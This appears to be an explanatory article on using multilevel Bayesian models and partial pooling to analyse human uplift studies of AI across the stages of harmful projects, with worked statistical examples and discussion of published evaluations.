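# Multilevel Bayesian models of AI uplift across tasks and attack-chain stages

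## What an uplift study measures, and why stage-by-stage results are noisy

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants an AI system, withhold it from the rest, and set everyone the same work. AI developers and governments use these studies to judge, among other things, whether a model would help someone without specialist training carry out a harmful project. Such a project has several parts, including ideation, acquisition and execution. A part that the study scores separately is called a stage, and the ordered stages that must all succeed make up an attack chain. Splitting the results by stage leaves little data for each one. One way to address this is to use a multilevel Bayesian model, which estimates all the stages together and lets each estimate draw on the others.

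### The two arms

Most of these studies aim to be randomised controlled trials. Researchers assign access to the AI at random, so the two groups (the arms of the trial) differ in talent, patience and background only by luck. If the AI arm does better by more than luck would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, bases its definition on this causal claim. A before-and-after comparison or a test of the model alone cannot support that claim.

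People in the control arm normally have internet access, so uplift is the gain over search engines, textbooks and videos, and its size depends on how good those are. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked AI tools for their control arm on both the devices and the network. This has become harder because, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, search engines now have AI built in and control participants can use commercial AI tools after hours. Such use makes uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose AI raises success from 20% to 40%, and one in five control participants secretly uses it with full benefit. The control arm then succeeds 24% of the time, and the measured gap is 16 percentage points instead of 20.

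The measured uplift also depends on what both arms receive. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based problems. The AI users did better on seven. On the eighth, they averaged 0.534 against 0.582 for the controls. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone a published paper that already contained the key information.

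Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful real-world tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separates "generative" uplift, where people plan from scratch with the model, from "revisionist" uplift, where they use it to improve a plan they already have. Here, uplift means the change in people's performance caused by access to AI, compared with the same work done without it, and it can be zero or negative.

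### One stage, the average stage, the whole chain

A study can report uplift at a single stage, average uplift over its stages, or uplift in completing the whole chain. These three measures can differ greatly.

In an invented chain of three stages, people without AI succeed 80%, 80% and 5% of the time. If success at each stage is independent of success at the others, 3.2% of people complete the chain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05). An AI that raises success at both easy stages to 90% but doesn't help with the hard one produces an average gain of 6.7 percentage points per stage and raises completion to about 4.1%. An AI that helps only with the hard stage, raising success from 5% to 15%, produces half the average gain but triples completion to 9.6%.

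A single overall figure can leave out results that a safety decision depends on. Zhang and colleagues report a large overall effect, but AI users did no better on one problem set. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) call for future evaluations to measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately, and to report results for each level of expertise. They also warn against directly comparing uplift figures from studies as different as written tests and laboratory work.

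Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants write plans. Experts who did not know which plans had AI help scored each stage and then the entire chain, so the scores are expert opinions about plans that nobody carried out. A gain on a single measure at a single stage could establish "material uplift" if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, was at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Noise at the stage level matters under this rule because an error at one stage can change the verdict for the whole study.

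### Four ways to state an effect

The simplest outcome to measure is whether each person succeeds at each stage. In a hypothetical study, 150 people attempt one stage, 75 with AI and 75 without.

| Arm | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 30 | 45 | 40% | 30/45 = 0.67 |
| Without AI | 15 | 60 | 20% | 15/60 = 0.25 |

The success rate is successes divided by people. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, here 40%/20% = 2. The odds are successes divided by failures. The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it, here 0.67/0.25, or about 2.67. The log odds ratio is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, here about 0.98.

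Statistical models mostly work with the log odds ratio, even though risk ratios are easier to read. Success rates stop at 100%, so AI cannot double the success rate at a stage where 60% of people already succeed. This makes risk ratios awkward for comparing an easy stage with a hard one. Odds have no upper limit, so the same odds ratio is possible at any stage where some people succeed and some fail. Taking the logarithm makes help and harm symmetric around zero, so doubling the odds gives +0.69, halving them gives −0.69, and no effect gives 0.

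A drawback of odds ratios is that readers mistake them for risk ratios. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The novices' adjusted accuracy went from roughly 5% to a little over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. The gap between the two figures is modest because success was rare. At a baseline of 50%, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

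### How wide the interval gets

An estimate from 150 people would come out differently with another 150. The standard error measures how much. For a log odds ratio it needs only the four counts in the table, a and b for successes and failures with AI, c and d for successes and failures without it:

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

With the counts above, the standard error is √(1/30 + 1/45 + 1/15 + 1/60), or about 0.37. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.25 to 1.71. Undoing the logarithm gives an odds ratio between 1.28 and 5.54. The AI may have helped a little or a great deal, even though the data for this stage are fairly good.

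Because the formula adds reciprocals, the smallest count adds the most uncertainty. The 15 successes in the control arm contribute nearly half of the sum under the square root. A study of a hard stage runs short of successes, and adding people who fail barely reduces the uncertainty.

The next table varies only the difficulty of the stage, keeping 75 people in each arm and a true odds ratio of 2. The calculation uses expected counts without rounding them to whole numbers.

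| Success without AI | Success with AI | Standard error | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 0.34 | 1.03 to 3.87 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 0.38 | 0.95 to 4.20 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 0.49 | 0.77 to 5.20 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.66 | 0.55 to 7.29 |

At a 50% baseline, the interval just excludes 1, the value that means no effect. At 5%, it runs from AI nearly halving the odds to AI multiplying them by seven. Matching the first row's precision at a 5% baseline would require about 288 people in each arm. Even the first row meets only the conventional standard of evidence. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which requires an estimate about 2.8 standard errors from no effect. A doubling of the odds in the first row is 2.1 standard errors from no effect.

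Seventy-five participants per arm is a realistic size for an uplift study. Hong and colleagues settled on about that many after assuming that 18.8% of the control arm would complete their core sequence of tasks. Only 6.6% did, and they later calculated that the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Many studies have been far smaller, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier ones with 8 to 10 participants. With five people in an arm, one person's success changes that arm's success rate by 20 percentage points.

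With several stages, noise can also make identical stages look different. Suppose five stages each have a 10% baseline and a true odds ratio of 2. If the errors in the five estimates are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the largest estimate will typically be near 3.5 and the smallest near 1.1. A reader would see one stage where AI is alarming and another where it barely matters, even though the difference is due to chance.

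### Prior, posterior and credible interval

Bayesian analysis assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown effect. The probabilities assigned before the data arrive are the prior, and combining them with the data gives the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior. Suppose that, before the invented trial of 150 people, an analyst's prior for the log odds ratio is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, which puts 95% of the probability on odds ratios between about 1/7 and 7. After the trial, the posterior centres on an odds ratio of about 2.4, slightly closer to no effect than the 2.67 in the raw data, with a 95% credible interval from 1.2 to 4.7. Given the prior and the model, the analyst can say there is a 95% probability that the odds ratio lies in that range. The confidence interval earlier in the section can't be read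 that way, because its 95% describes how often intervals built this way would contain the true value over many repeated studies.

### The shape of the data

The models in the rest of the discussion assume a particular layout. Every participant attempts every stage, which statisticians describe as participants crossed with stages. Each participant belongs to one arm throughout, and has a level of expertise that the researchers recorded at the start. The data then form a long list with one row for each person at each stage:

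| Participant | Arm | Expertise | Stage | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | novice | ideation | yes |
| 1 | AI | novice | acquisition | no |
| 1 | AI | novice | execution | no |
| 2 | internet | trained | ideation | yes |
| 2 | internet | trained | acquisition | yes |
| 2 | internet | trained | execution | no |

With 150 people and five stages, the list has 750 rows, but they are not independent because a capable person tends to do well at several stages. A model that ignores this will produce inaccurate uncertainty estimates.

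Real studies don't fit the layout exactly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between AI and no AI across tasks in a fixed order, while each of the 47 participants in the technical cohort stayed in one condition and typically did a single task. Alternating lets researchers compare people with themselves, but what someone learns from the AI on one task may carry over to the next. The technical cohort's design avoids that problem but provides very little information about how one person's results on different tasks are related.

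Splitting participants by expertise further reduces the data behind each comparison. If 75 people per arm are divided equally between two skill levels, each comparison at each stage has about 37 people per arm. At a 5% baseline success rate, there is about a 15% chance that nobody in the control group succeeds. The observed odds of success without AI are then zero, so the odds ratio has no finite value and the standard error formula requires dividing by zero.

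The people who attempted the stage with no successes also attempted the other stages, with the same AI or the same search engines, and some of them succeeded there. Those results may inform the estimate of how much the AI helps at the stage with no successes, but they may mislead if that stage is unlike the rest. The analyst has to decide whether to use them.

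## How partial pooling combines the estimates of several stages

Suppose a study has produced a log odds ratio and a standard error for each stage. The analyst must then decide how much the results at the other stages should influence each stage's estimate. That influence can range from none to complete, and partial pooling sets it between the two, depending on how noisy each stage's result is and how much the stages differ.

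### Three ways to estimate the effects

In the formulas below, y_k is the estimated log odds ratio at stage k, s_k is its standard error, and theta_k is the true effect at that stage.

With no pooling, the analyst estimates theta_k using only the data from stage k. The estimate is y_k, and the 95% interval is y_k ± 1.96 s_k.

Under complete pooling, the analyst assumes that AI has the same true effect at every stage, so that the estimates differ only through chance. The best estimate of the common effect is then a weighted average, in which precise stages count for more:

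common effect = (sum of y_k/s_k²) / (sum of 1/s_k²)

This estimate has a narrow interval because it uses all the data, but it rules out any difference between stages from the start.

Under partial pooling, the analyst lets the stages' true effects differ but assumes that they come from a common distribution with mean mu and standard deviation tau. Each stage's estimate becomes a weighted average of its own result and mu. Statisticians call this pull toward mu "shrinkage". *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) describes partial pooling as a compromise between estimating each stage separately and assuming that all stages have the same effect.

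### Deriving the shrinkage formula

The estimate at each stage scatters around the true effect there because of chance:

y_k ~ Normal(theta_k, s_k²)

The true effects scatter around the average effect:

theta_k ~ Normal(mu, tau²)

The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution", and the second number in each bracket is the variance (the square of the standard deviation). For now, we treat mu and tau as known.

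The distribution of true effects serves as the prior for theta_k. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data, which here means multiplying two bell curves:

exp[−(y_k − theta_k)²/(2s_k²)] × exp[−(theta_k − mu)²/(2tau²)]

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Expanding the squares and keeping only the terms that contain theta_k gives

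−½ × [(1/s_k² + 1/tau²) × theta_k² − 2 × (y_k/s_k² + mu/tau²) × theta_k]

This is the exponent of another bell curve. For a bell curve with mean m and variance V, the corresponding terms are −½ × [theta_k²/V − 2m × theta_k/V]. Matching the two expressions gives

1/V = 1/s_k² + 1/tau²

m = V × (y_k/s_k² + mu/tau²)

The reciprocal of a variance measures precision, so the posterior precision is the precision of the stage's own data plus the precision of the prior. Now define

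B_k = s_k² / (s_k² + tau²)

and the results simplify to

posterior mean = B_k × mu + (1 − B_k) × y_k

posterior variance = (1 − B_k) × s_k²

B_k, the weight on the average effect, increases with the noise in the stage's own result and decreases as the true effects vary more across stages.

The invented trial of 150 people gave a log odds ratio of 0.98 with a standard error of 0.37. Suppose mu is 0.5 (an odds ratio of 1.65) and tau is 0.4, so that 95% of true odds ratios lie between about 0.75 and 3.6. The table compares that trial's stage with a harder stage that has the same estimate but a standard error of 0.66.

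| Stage | Odds ratio, no pooling | 95% interval | B_k | Odds ratio, partial pooling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2.67 | 1.28 to 5.54 | 0.46 | 2.13 | 1.25 to 3.64 |
| Hard | 2.67 | 0.73 to 9.72 | 0.73 | 1.88 | 0.96 to 3.67 |

Both estimates fall, and the hard stage's estimate falls further. Its interval also becomes much narrower, even though there are no new data on that stage. The extra precision comes from the assumption that the stage's true effect is similar to those of the other stages.

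As tau approaches 0, B_k approaches 1 and every stage's estimate approaches mu (complete pooling). As tau becomes very large, B_k approaches 0 and each estimate approaches the stage's own result, y_k, with variance s_k² (no pooling). When tau equals s_k, the estimate is halfway between y_k and mu.

In practice the study must estimate both mu and tau. For a given tau, the estimate of mu is a weighted average of the stage results with weights 1/(s_k² + tau²). Uncertainty about mu adds B_k² times the variance of that average to each stage's posterior variance, so the pooled intervals in the table are somewhat too narrow. Tau is hard to estimate with only a few stages.

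### Eight coaching programmes

The best-known example of this model comes from education. Rubin (1981), in *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments*, analysed trials of coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test, in eight schools. Each school ran its own randomised experiment. The verbal test had a scale from 200 to 800, and an effect of 8 points meant roughly one more correct answer. Gelman and colleagues give these results:

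| School | Estimated effect | Standard error | Mean after partial pooling | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 8 | 8 |

The data are compatible with identical effects in all eight schools. Taken separately, the programmes seem to range from slightly harmful to very effective, but the standard deviation of the eight estimates is only about 10. With standard errors this large, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 13. Complete pooling gives a common effect of 7.7 points with a standard error of 4.1.

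The schools' results are also compatible with moderate differences. If mu is 8 and tau is 5, school A's standard error of 15 gives B = 225/250 = 0.9, so its estimate is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 28 = 10. School G's standard error of 10 gives B = 100/125 = 0.8, so its estimate is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 18, also 10. School A's 10-point lead over school G disappears because its result was noisier. The published means of 11 and 10 differ slightly because the full analysis averages over all plausible values of tau instead of fixing one.

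One of Rubin's aims was to improve the estimate for the school with the largest observed effect, where luck is most likely to have inflated the result. He also checked the model by assuming it was correct and simulating repeat experiments in the same eight schools.

The schools suit the model unusually well. The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, in a passage quoted in the tutorial *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, explains that there was no prior reason to expect any programme to be more effective than another. The schools also ran separate experiments on separate students, so the errors in their estimates were independent. In an uplift study, however, the same participants usually attempt every stage. If the AI arm happens to contain more capable people, the estimates for all the stages will be too high, and pooling them will not remove that error.

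### The James–Stein result

The derivation above assumed that the true effects come from a common distribution. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that shrinkage can reduce error even without that assumption. James and Stein gave an explicit formula for the shrinkage in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961).

Their simplest case has K independent estimates, each with a normal error and a standard error of 1. The analyst picks a guess for each true value before seeing the data, and S is the sum of the squared distances between estimates and guesses. The James–Stein estimate is

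guess_k + (1 − (K − 2)/S) × (y_k − guess_k)

The measure of performance is the total squared error, summed over all the estimates. Without shrinkage, its expected value is K. When there are at least three quantities to estimate, the formula brings the expected total below K, whatever the true values and guesses are. The expected total falls to 2 if the guesses are exactly right. With only one or two quantities, no method can do at least as well as the unshrunk estimates for all true values and better for some.

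The improvement is possible because noise puts the estimates, on average, farther from the guesses in squared distance than the true values are. Pulling the estimates toward the guesses corrects for some of that noise.

Efron and Morris (1975) connected the James–Stein formula to partial pooling in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. If the true values follow a normal distribution around the guesses, (K − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + tau²), which equals B_k when every standard error is 1. The formula is therefore partial pooling with the amount of shrinkage estimated from the data.

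Analysts of uplift studies would normally shrink the stage estimates toward their average rather than toward guesses made in advance. Estimating that average uses up some information, so K − 3 replaces K − 2 in the formula, and the guaranteed improvement requires at least four stages. If five stages have equally precise estimates and share one true effect, the expected total error falls from 5 to 3. If the true effects instead have a standard deviation of two standard errors, the guaranteed saving is less than 4%.

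Efron and Morris tested shrinkage on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats in 1970 to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. On a transformed scale that gave every estimate about the same standard error, the total squared error was 17.56 without shrinkage and 5.01 with it. Shrinkage improved the prediction for 15 players and worsened it for three, including the best hitter.

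The theorem guarantees a lower expected total error, but not a lower expected error for any particular estimate. The total also weights every error equally, whereas a safety decision may depend on a single stage.

Uplift studies also depart from the simplest case because their stages have unequal standard errors. Efron and Morris extended the method to unequal standard errors using data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest estimated rate had 29% more cases than expected for the ages of the people sampled, but its standard error was large, so its estimate shrank to 3.5%. The next city's estimate was much more precise and shrank only from 21% to 19%. Partial pooling can therefore change the order of the estimates as well as their size, and the stage with the highest estimate can lose first place if it had too few successes for a precise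 estimate.

### Many stages, many comparisons

Testing several stages raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. With eight independent tests at the 5% level and no true effects, that chance is 34%. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests and so widens every confidence interval.

Gelman and colleagues argue that a multilevel model usually makes a correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary. A classical correction widens the intervals around the estimates without moving them, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates toward each other. It moves them most when the true differences are small compared with the noise, which is when spurious differences are most common.

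Partial pooling makes fewer comparisons between stages statistically significant. For two stages with the same standard error s, it multiplies the difference between the estimates by 1 − B, but the standard deviation of that difference by only √(1 − B). The ratio of the difference to its standard deviation, which determines significance, is therefore multiplied by √(1 − B). If tau equals s, a difference that was 2.5 times its standard error becomes about 1.8 times its standard deviation after pooling, and is no longer significant at the 5% level.

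In the earlier example, five stages each had a true odds ratio of 2, but chance typically spread their estimates from about 1.1 to 3.5. If an analyst sets mu at the true average and tau at 0.2, partial pooling moves the lowest and highest estimates to about 1.8 and 2.2, which removes most of the apparent difference between alarming and harmless stages.

Gelman and colleagues tested the argument by simulating the eight-schools study 1,000 times, with true effects that had a standard deviation of 5 points. They compared every pair of schools in each simulation.

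| Result | No pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant comparisons with the correct sign | 63% | 89% |
| Simulations with at least one significant comparison | 47% | 5% |

When the standard deviation of the true effects was raised to 10, partial pooling still produced fewer significant differences than no pooling (3% versus 12%), and a larger share of them had the correct sign (96% versus 86%). The drawback is that some real differences go unreported.

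Partial pooling can also make it easier to conclude that individual effects differ from zero. Gelman and colleagues analysed a trial of support for premature and low-birth-weight infants at eight sites, split by birth weight. Four of the Bonferroni-corrected intervals included zero, while none of the multilevel intervals came close to it. The multilevel model supported more claims of benefit because it pulled each estimate toward a clearly positive average.

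In an uplift study, that could produce false alarms. Suppose mu is 0.7, tau is 0.3, and a hard stage with a standard error of 0.66 shows no effect in its own data. The partially pooled odds ratio is about 1.8, with an interval from 1.05 to 3.05. An analyst would therefore report uplift at a stage where the only direct evidence suggests none. That conclusion is reasonable if the stages are this similar, but it depends almost entirely on that assumption.

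Gelman and colleagues state that the method depends on exchangeability, which means that nothing known before seeing the data marks one effect as likely to differ from another. If there is such information, the model should include it, for example by letting the average effect vary with the difficulty of the stage. They also doubt that effects are ever exactly zero in social research, and worry more about getting the sign or size of an effect wrong. They accept that true zeros make more sense in fields such as genetics.

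Gelman and colleagues' easiest examples involve the same outcome at different sites. The stages of an uplift study are different outcomes, often for the same people, and they warn that modeling different outcomes "often requires a bigger methodological and conceptual jump." They modeled eight cognitive tests of infants together, but those tests measured related abilities, and the model allowed the effect to vary with the child's age and with whether the test was verbal. Ideation and execution may have less in common than those tests do.

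### The logistic version for pass/fail data

The normal model starts from a log odds ratio and a standard error, and neither exists in usable form when an arm has no successes. A logistic multilevel model avoids this by working directly with each person's result. Let p_ik be the probability that person i succeeds at stage k, and let AI_i be 1 for people with AI and 0 for people without it. Then

success_ik ~ Bernoulli(p_ik)

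log[p_ik / (1 − p_ik)] = alpha_k + theta_k × AI_i

theta_k ~ Normal(mu, tau²)

A Bernoulli distribution describes a single attempt that either succeeds or fails. The stage intercept alpha_k is the log odds of success without AI, so a lower value means a harder stage. The effect theta_k is the log odds ratio, as before. In the invented trial of 150 people, alpha_k was −1.39, which is a 20% success rate. Adding an effect of 0.98 gives −0.41, which is a 40% success rate with AI.

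The analyst can give the intercepts their own common distribution or estimate each one separately. Mu, tau and the intercepts also need priors. Because the same people attempt several stages, the model usually needs a participant effect. Hong and colleagues fitted models to their five laboratory tasks with and without a participant effect, and with and without partial pooling across tasks.

Consider a stage where 3 of 37 people succeed with AI and 0 of 37 succeed without it. The odds ratio that best fits these results alone is infinite. If the other stages imply a mean log odds ratio (mu) of 0.7 and a between-stage standard deviation (tau) of 0.4, partial pooling gives an odds ratio of about 2.3, slightly above the 2.0 of an average stage. The estimate comes mostly from the other stages because three successes provide little information.

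The logistic model also treats a doubling of the odds of success as the same effect at every stage, although the risk ratio is larger where success is rare. Pooling odds ratios is therefore not equivalent to pooling risk ratios.

Software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw thousands of sets of parameter values from this model's posterior, because no simple formula gives the posterior directly. The analyst can convert each set into success rates or risk ratios and read the intervals from the results.

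### The same model in tests of AI systems

The UK AI Security Institute uses multilevel models to analyse tests of AI systems working without a human participant. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and a software package for this. The data come from repeated runs on tasks grouped by subject area, and the model partially pools results across those levels.

One of Luettgau and colleagues' examples resembles an uplift study. They tested four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with about ten attempts per task in each configuration. For two of the models, they varied how much reasoning the model did before answering, much as researchers vary access to AI in a human trial, and estimated the effect on success. Unlike a person, an AI system can repeat a task with no memory of earlier attempts. Across these repeated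 attempts, a model usually either passed or failed a task every time, so they used a version of the logistic model that gives each task its own success rate.

Luettgau and colleagues' prior for the spread of the reasoning effects, tau, would be risky in a small human study. It puts about 95% of its probability on values below 0.2 on the log odds scale. If tau were 0.1, a stage with a standard error of 0.37 would get 93% of its estimate from the average across stages. The GAIA example had 11,650 observations, but an uplift trial with 75 people per arm would have far less data to outweigh such a prior.

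They also treat two results as equivalent when the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A stage with very few successes can have an interval wide enough to contain almost any other stage's, so researchers using this rule in an uplift study could mistake a lack of data for evidence that two stages are the same.

Luettgau and colleagues say their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons because one model estimates all the parameters together. By Gelman and colleagues' argument, the protection comes from shrinkage, so a single model that estimated every stage without pooling would offer no more protection than separate analyses.

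Later work gives some support for using the framework with small datasets. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares it with the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples groups of observations. The multilevel estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. This stability is useful, but shrinkage produces it by design, and an estimate can be stable because the model keeps pulling it toward the wrong average.

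*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on rules for ending AI evaluations early, uses a multilevel model to resolve comparisons that were undecided when analysed individually. The UK AI Security Institute's web summary of *HiBayES* suggests that the framework could eventually predict the results of human uplift studies from automated benchmarks. The examples in the HiBayES paper include no human participants, so they do not test this.

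## When stages are alike enough to pool

Partial pooling treats the true effects at different stages as draws from a common distribution. That assumption was easy to accept for eight coaching programmes that prepared students for the same test. The stages of a harmful project can be as different as writing a plan and carrying it out by hand. An analyst who pools them therefore has to decide whether anything known in advance gives reason to expect different effects at some stages, and how widely the effects are likely to vary.

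### What exchangeability means

Stage effects are exchangeable if shuffling the stage labels would not change what the analyst believes about them before seeing the results. In symbols, for every reordering π of the K stages,

p(theta_1, ..., theta_K) = p(theta_π(1), ..., theta_π(K))

Stage effects are not exchangeable if knowing the stages' names would lead the analyst to expect a larger effect in one stage, or similar effects in two particular stages. This judgement depends on what the analyst knows, so an analyst who assumes exchangeability may have to drop that assumption after learning more about the stages.

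Effects can be exchangeable without being equal. Suppose an analyst is certain that AI helps with exactly one of five stages but has no idea which. Shuffling the stage labels leaves this belief unchanged, so the effects are exchangeable even though they are unequal. A normal distribution describes such a belief badly, which is one reason to consider the heavy-tailed alternatives discussed later.

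Exchangeable effects need not be independent either. In the same example, finding the one stage where AI helps shows that it doesn't help at the other four. In the usual model, a large effect at one stage raises the estimate of mu, and so raises the expected effect at every other stage. If the prior for mu has a standard deviation of 1 and tau is 0.5, the prior correlation between any two stage effects is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Pooling relies on this correlation, because if the effects were independent, the result at one stage would give no information about the others.

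Bruno de Finetti's theorem connects exchangeability to the multilevel model. If an analyst would regard any number of further stages as exchangeable with those in the study, their beliefs are equivalent to treating the stage effects as independent draws from a common but unknown distribution. The theorem does not imply that this distribution is normal; that is a separate assumption.

### Three hard cases

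Ideation and hands-on execution are not alike enough to pool. Before any trial, most analysts would expect a chatbot to help more with a written plan than with manual work, where skill comes largely from practice. Pooling the two stages pulls the estimated ideation effect down and the estimated execution effect up, toward an average that may describe neither. If the gap is large, the estimate of tau will rise and the model will pool every stage less, including those that are alike.

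Stages that draw on the same knowledge are harder to spot. Suppose two of five stages depend on the same body of theory. An AI that explains the theory well helps with both, and an AI that gets it wrong hurts both. The analyst has no reason to expect a larger effect at either stage than at the other three, but does expect the two effects to resemble each other, so the five stages are not exchangeable. The ordinary model still treats the two effects as independent evidence about the average stage. If tau is 0.5 and the two effects have a correlation of 0.8 around mu, their mean has a variance of 0.225 around mu, compared with 0.25 for a single stage and 0.125 for the mean of two unrelated stages. The second stage therefore adds very little information about mu. An additional term shared by the two stages can represent their resemblance in the model.

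A multilevel model can also predict the uplift for a stage that the study never measured. The variance of that prediction is tau² plus the squared standard error of mu. Suppose the estimate of mu is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, and tau is 0.4. The odds ratio for a typical stage is then 1.65, with an interval from 1.11 to 2.44, but the interval for an unmeasured stage runs from 0.69 to 3.96. Hong and colleagues report a prediction of this kind for a hypothetical laboratory task.

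Even the wider interval assumes that the missing stage is exchangeable with the measured ones. Researchers tend to leave a stage out because it is too dangerous, slow, expensive or difficult to test, and any of these reasons could be related to how much AI would help. If one is, the prediction may be badly wrong, and the study's own data would not show the error.

### How much uplift varied across computer-based tasks

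In Zhang and colleagues' study, uplift varied widely even though all the work happened on a computer. Time limits on the eight sets of problems ranged from an hour and a half for a single question to 13 hours for the longest problem. The AI users could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The overall odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so the AI users were about 3.4 times as accurate. Chan and colleagues mistakenly repeat the "4.16 times more accurate" wording in their review.

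Zhang and colleagues give average scores for both arms on these tasks. The last two columns follow from those scores if each is treated as a success rate.

| Task | Score without AI | Score with AI | Ratio of scores | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting questions | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Questions on practical work | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| A coding task | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 | 17.5 |
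| A long design problem | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The spread across these rows is wider than is typical, since they include both the largest gap in the study and the only task set without a gain. Only about 15 people attempted the coding task, so its odds ratio is very imprecise. Nobody in either arm scored on another coding task, so the effect of AI there is unknown.

The long design problem had six parts that participants did in order, much like the stages of a project. AI users and controls did equally well on the first part, the AI users did better on the fourth, and the controls did better on the second, third and fifth. With about 15 people, chance could explain much of this. Still, AI seems to have helped on at least one part, which the overall score doesn't show.

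Task type is also confounded with participant type. The participants without science backgrounds answered the question sets, while the technical cohort did the coding tasks and the design problem. A difference in uplift between the two kinds of task could therefore come from differences between the two groups.

It is unclear how much the overall odds ratio of 4.16 depends on pooling. Zhang and colleagues say they adjusted the accuracy figures for variability, but they specify a mixed-effects (multilevel) model only for their 28 measures of how participants worked, such as whether people corrected major errors. That model includes an effect for each participant and each question, and it gives every task set a separate average in each arm. It therefore estimates the effect of AI on each task set without using the effects on the others, and the overall effect is their simple average. If the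 accuracy analysis worked the same way, 4.16 summarises eight effects that the model did not treat as alike.

Physical work may differ more. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in success on any of their hands-on tasks, and Chan and colleagues take the contrast between the two studies as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The studies also differed in participants, scoring and time allowed, so the contrast is weak evidence that the kind of work explains the different results.

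Text-based work has not always shown large uplift either. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of 100 people using GPT-4 and a RAND exercise that compared attack plans written with and without AI. Neither found a significant difference. Hands-on tasks can also differ from each other. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions for one task but struggled with another. The second task required the models to analyse data and recommend specific materials, and they often made mistakes.

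### Putting a known difference into the model

An analyst who expects text-based and physical stages to differ doesn't have to give up pooling. The difference can enter the model as a stage-level predictor:

theta_k = mu + beta × x_k + u_k

u_k ~ Normal(0, tau²)

Here x_k is 1 for a text-based stage and 0 for a physical one, so mu is the average effect for physical stages and mu + beta the average for text-based stages. The term u_k is the part of a stage's effect that its type doesn't explain. Only the u_k need to be exchangeable. Each stage's estimate shrinks toward the average for its own type, and tau measures how much the u_k vary.

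In an invented trial with five stages, every log odds ratio has a standard error of 0.4. Without the predictor, the estimated tau is 0.47. The predictor explains so much of the spread between stages that the point estimate of tau drops to zero, so the last column uses 0.2 to allow for some remaining difference.

| Stage | Type | Odds ratio, no pooling | Pooled without predictor | Pooled with predictor |
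|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 | text | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | physical | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | physical | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | physical | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Without the predictor, all five estimates move toward an odds ratio of 1.9, which is not close to any stage's own result. With it, the model pools the text-based stages with each other, and the physical stages no longer lower their estimates. The second stage's estimate rises above that stage's own result.

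The predictor's effect is poorly estimated. The odds ratio for text-based stages is about 2.9 times that for physical stages, but the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 6.5 even if tau is known to be 0.2.

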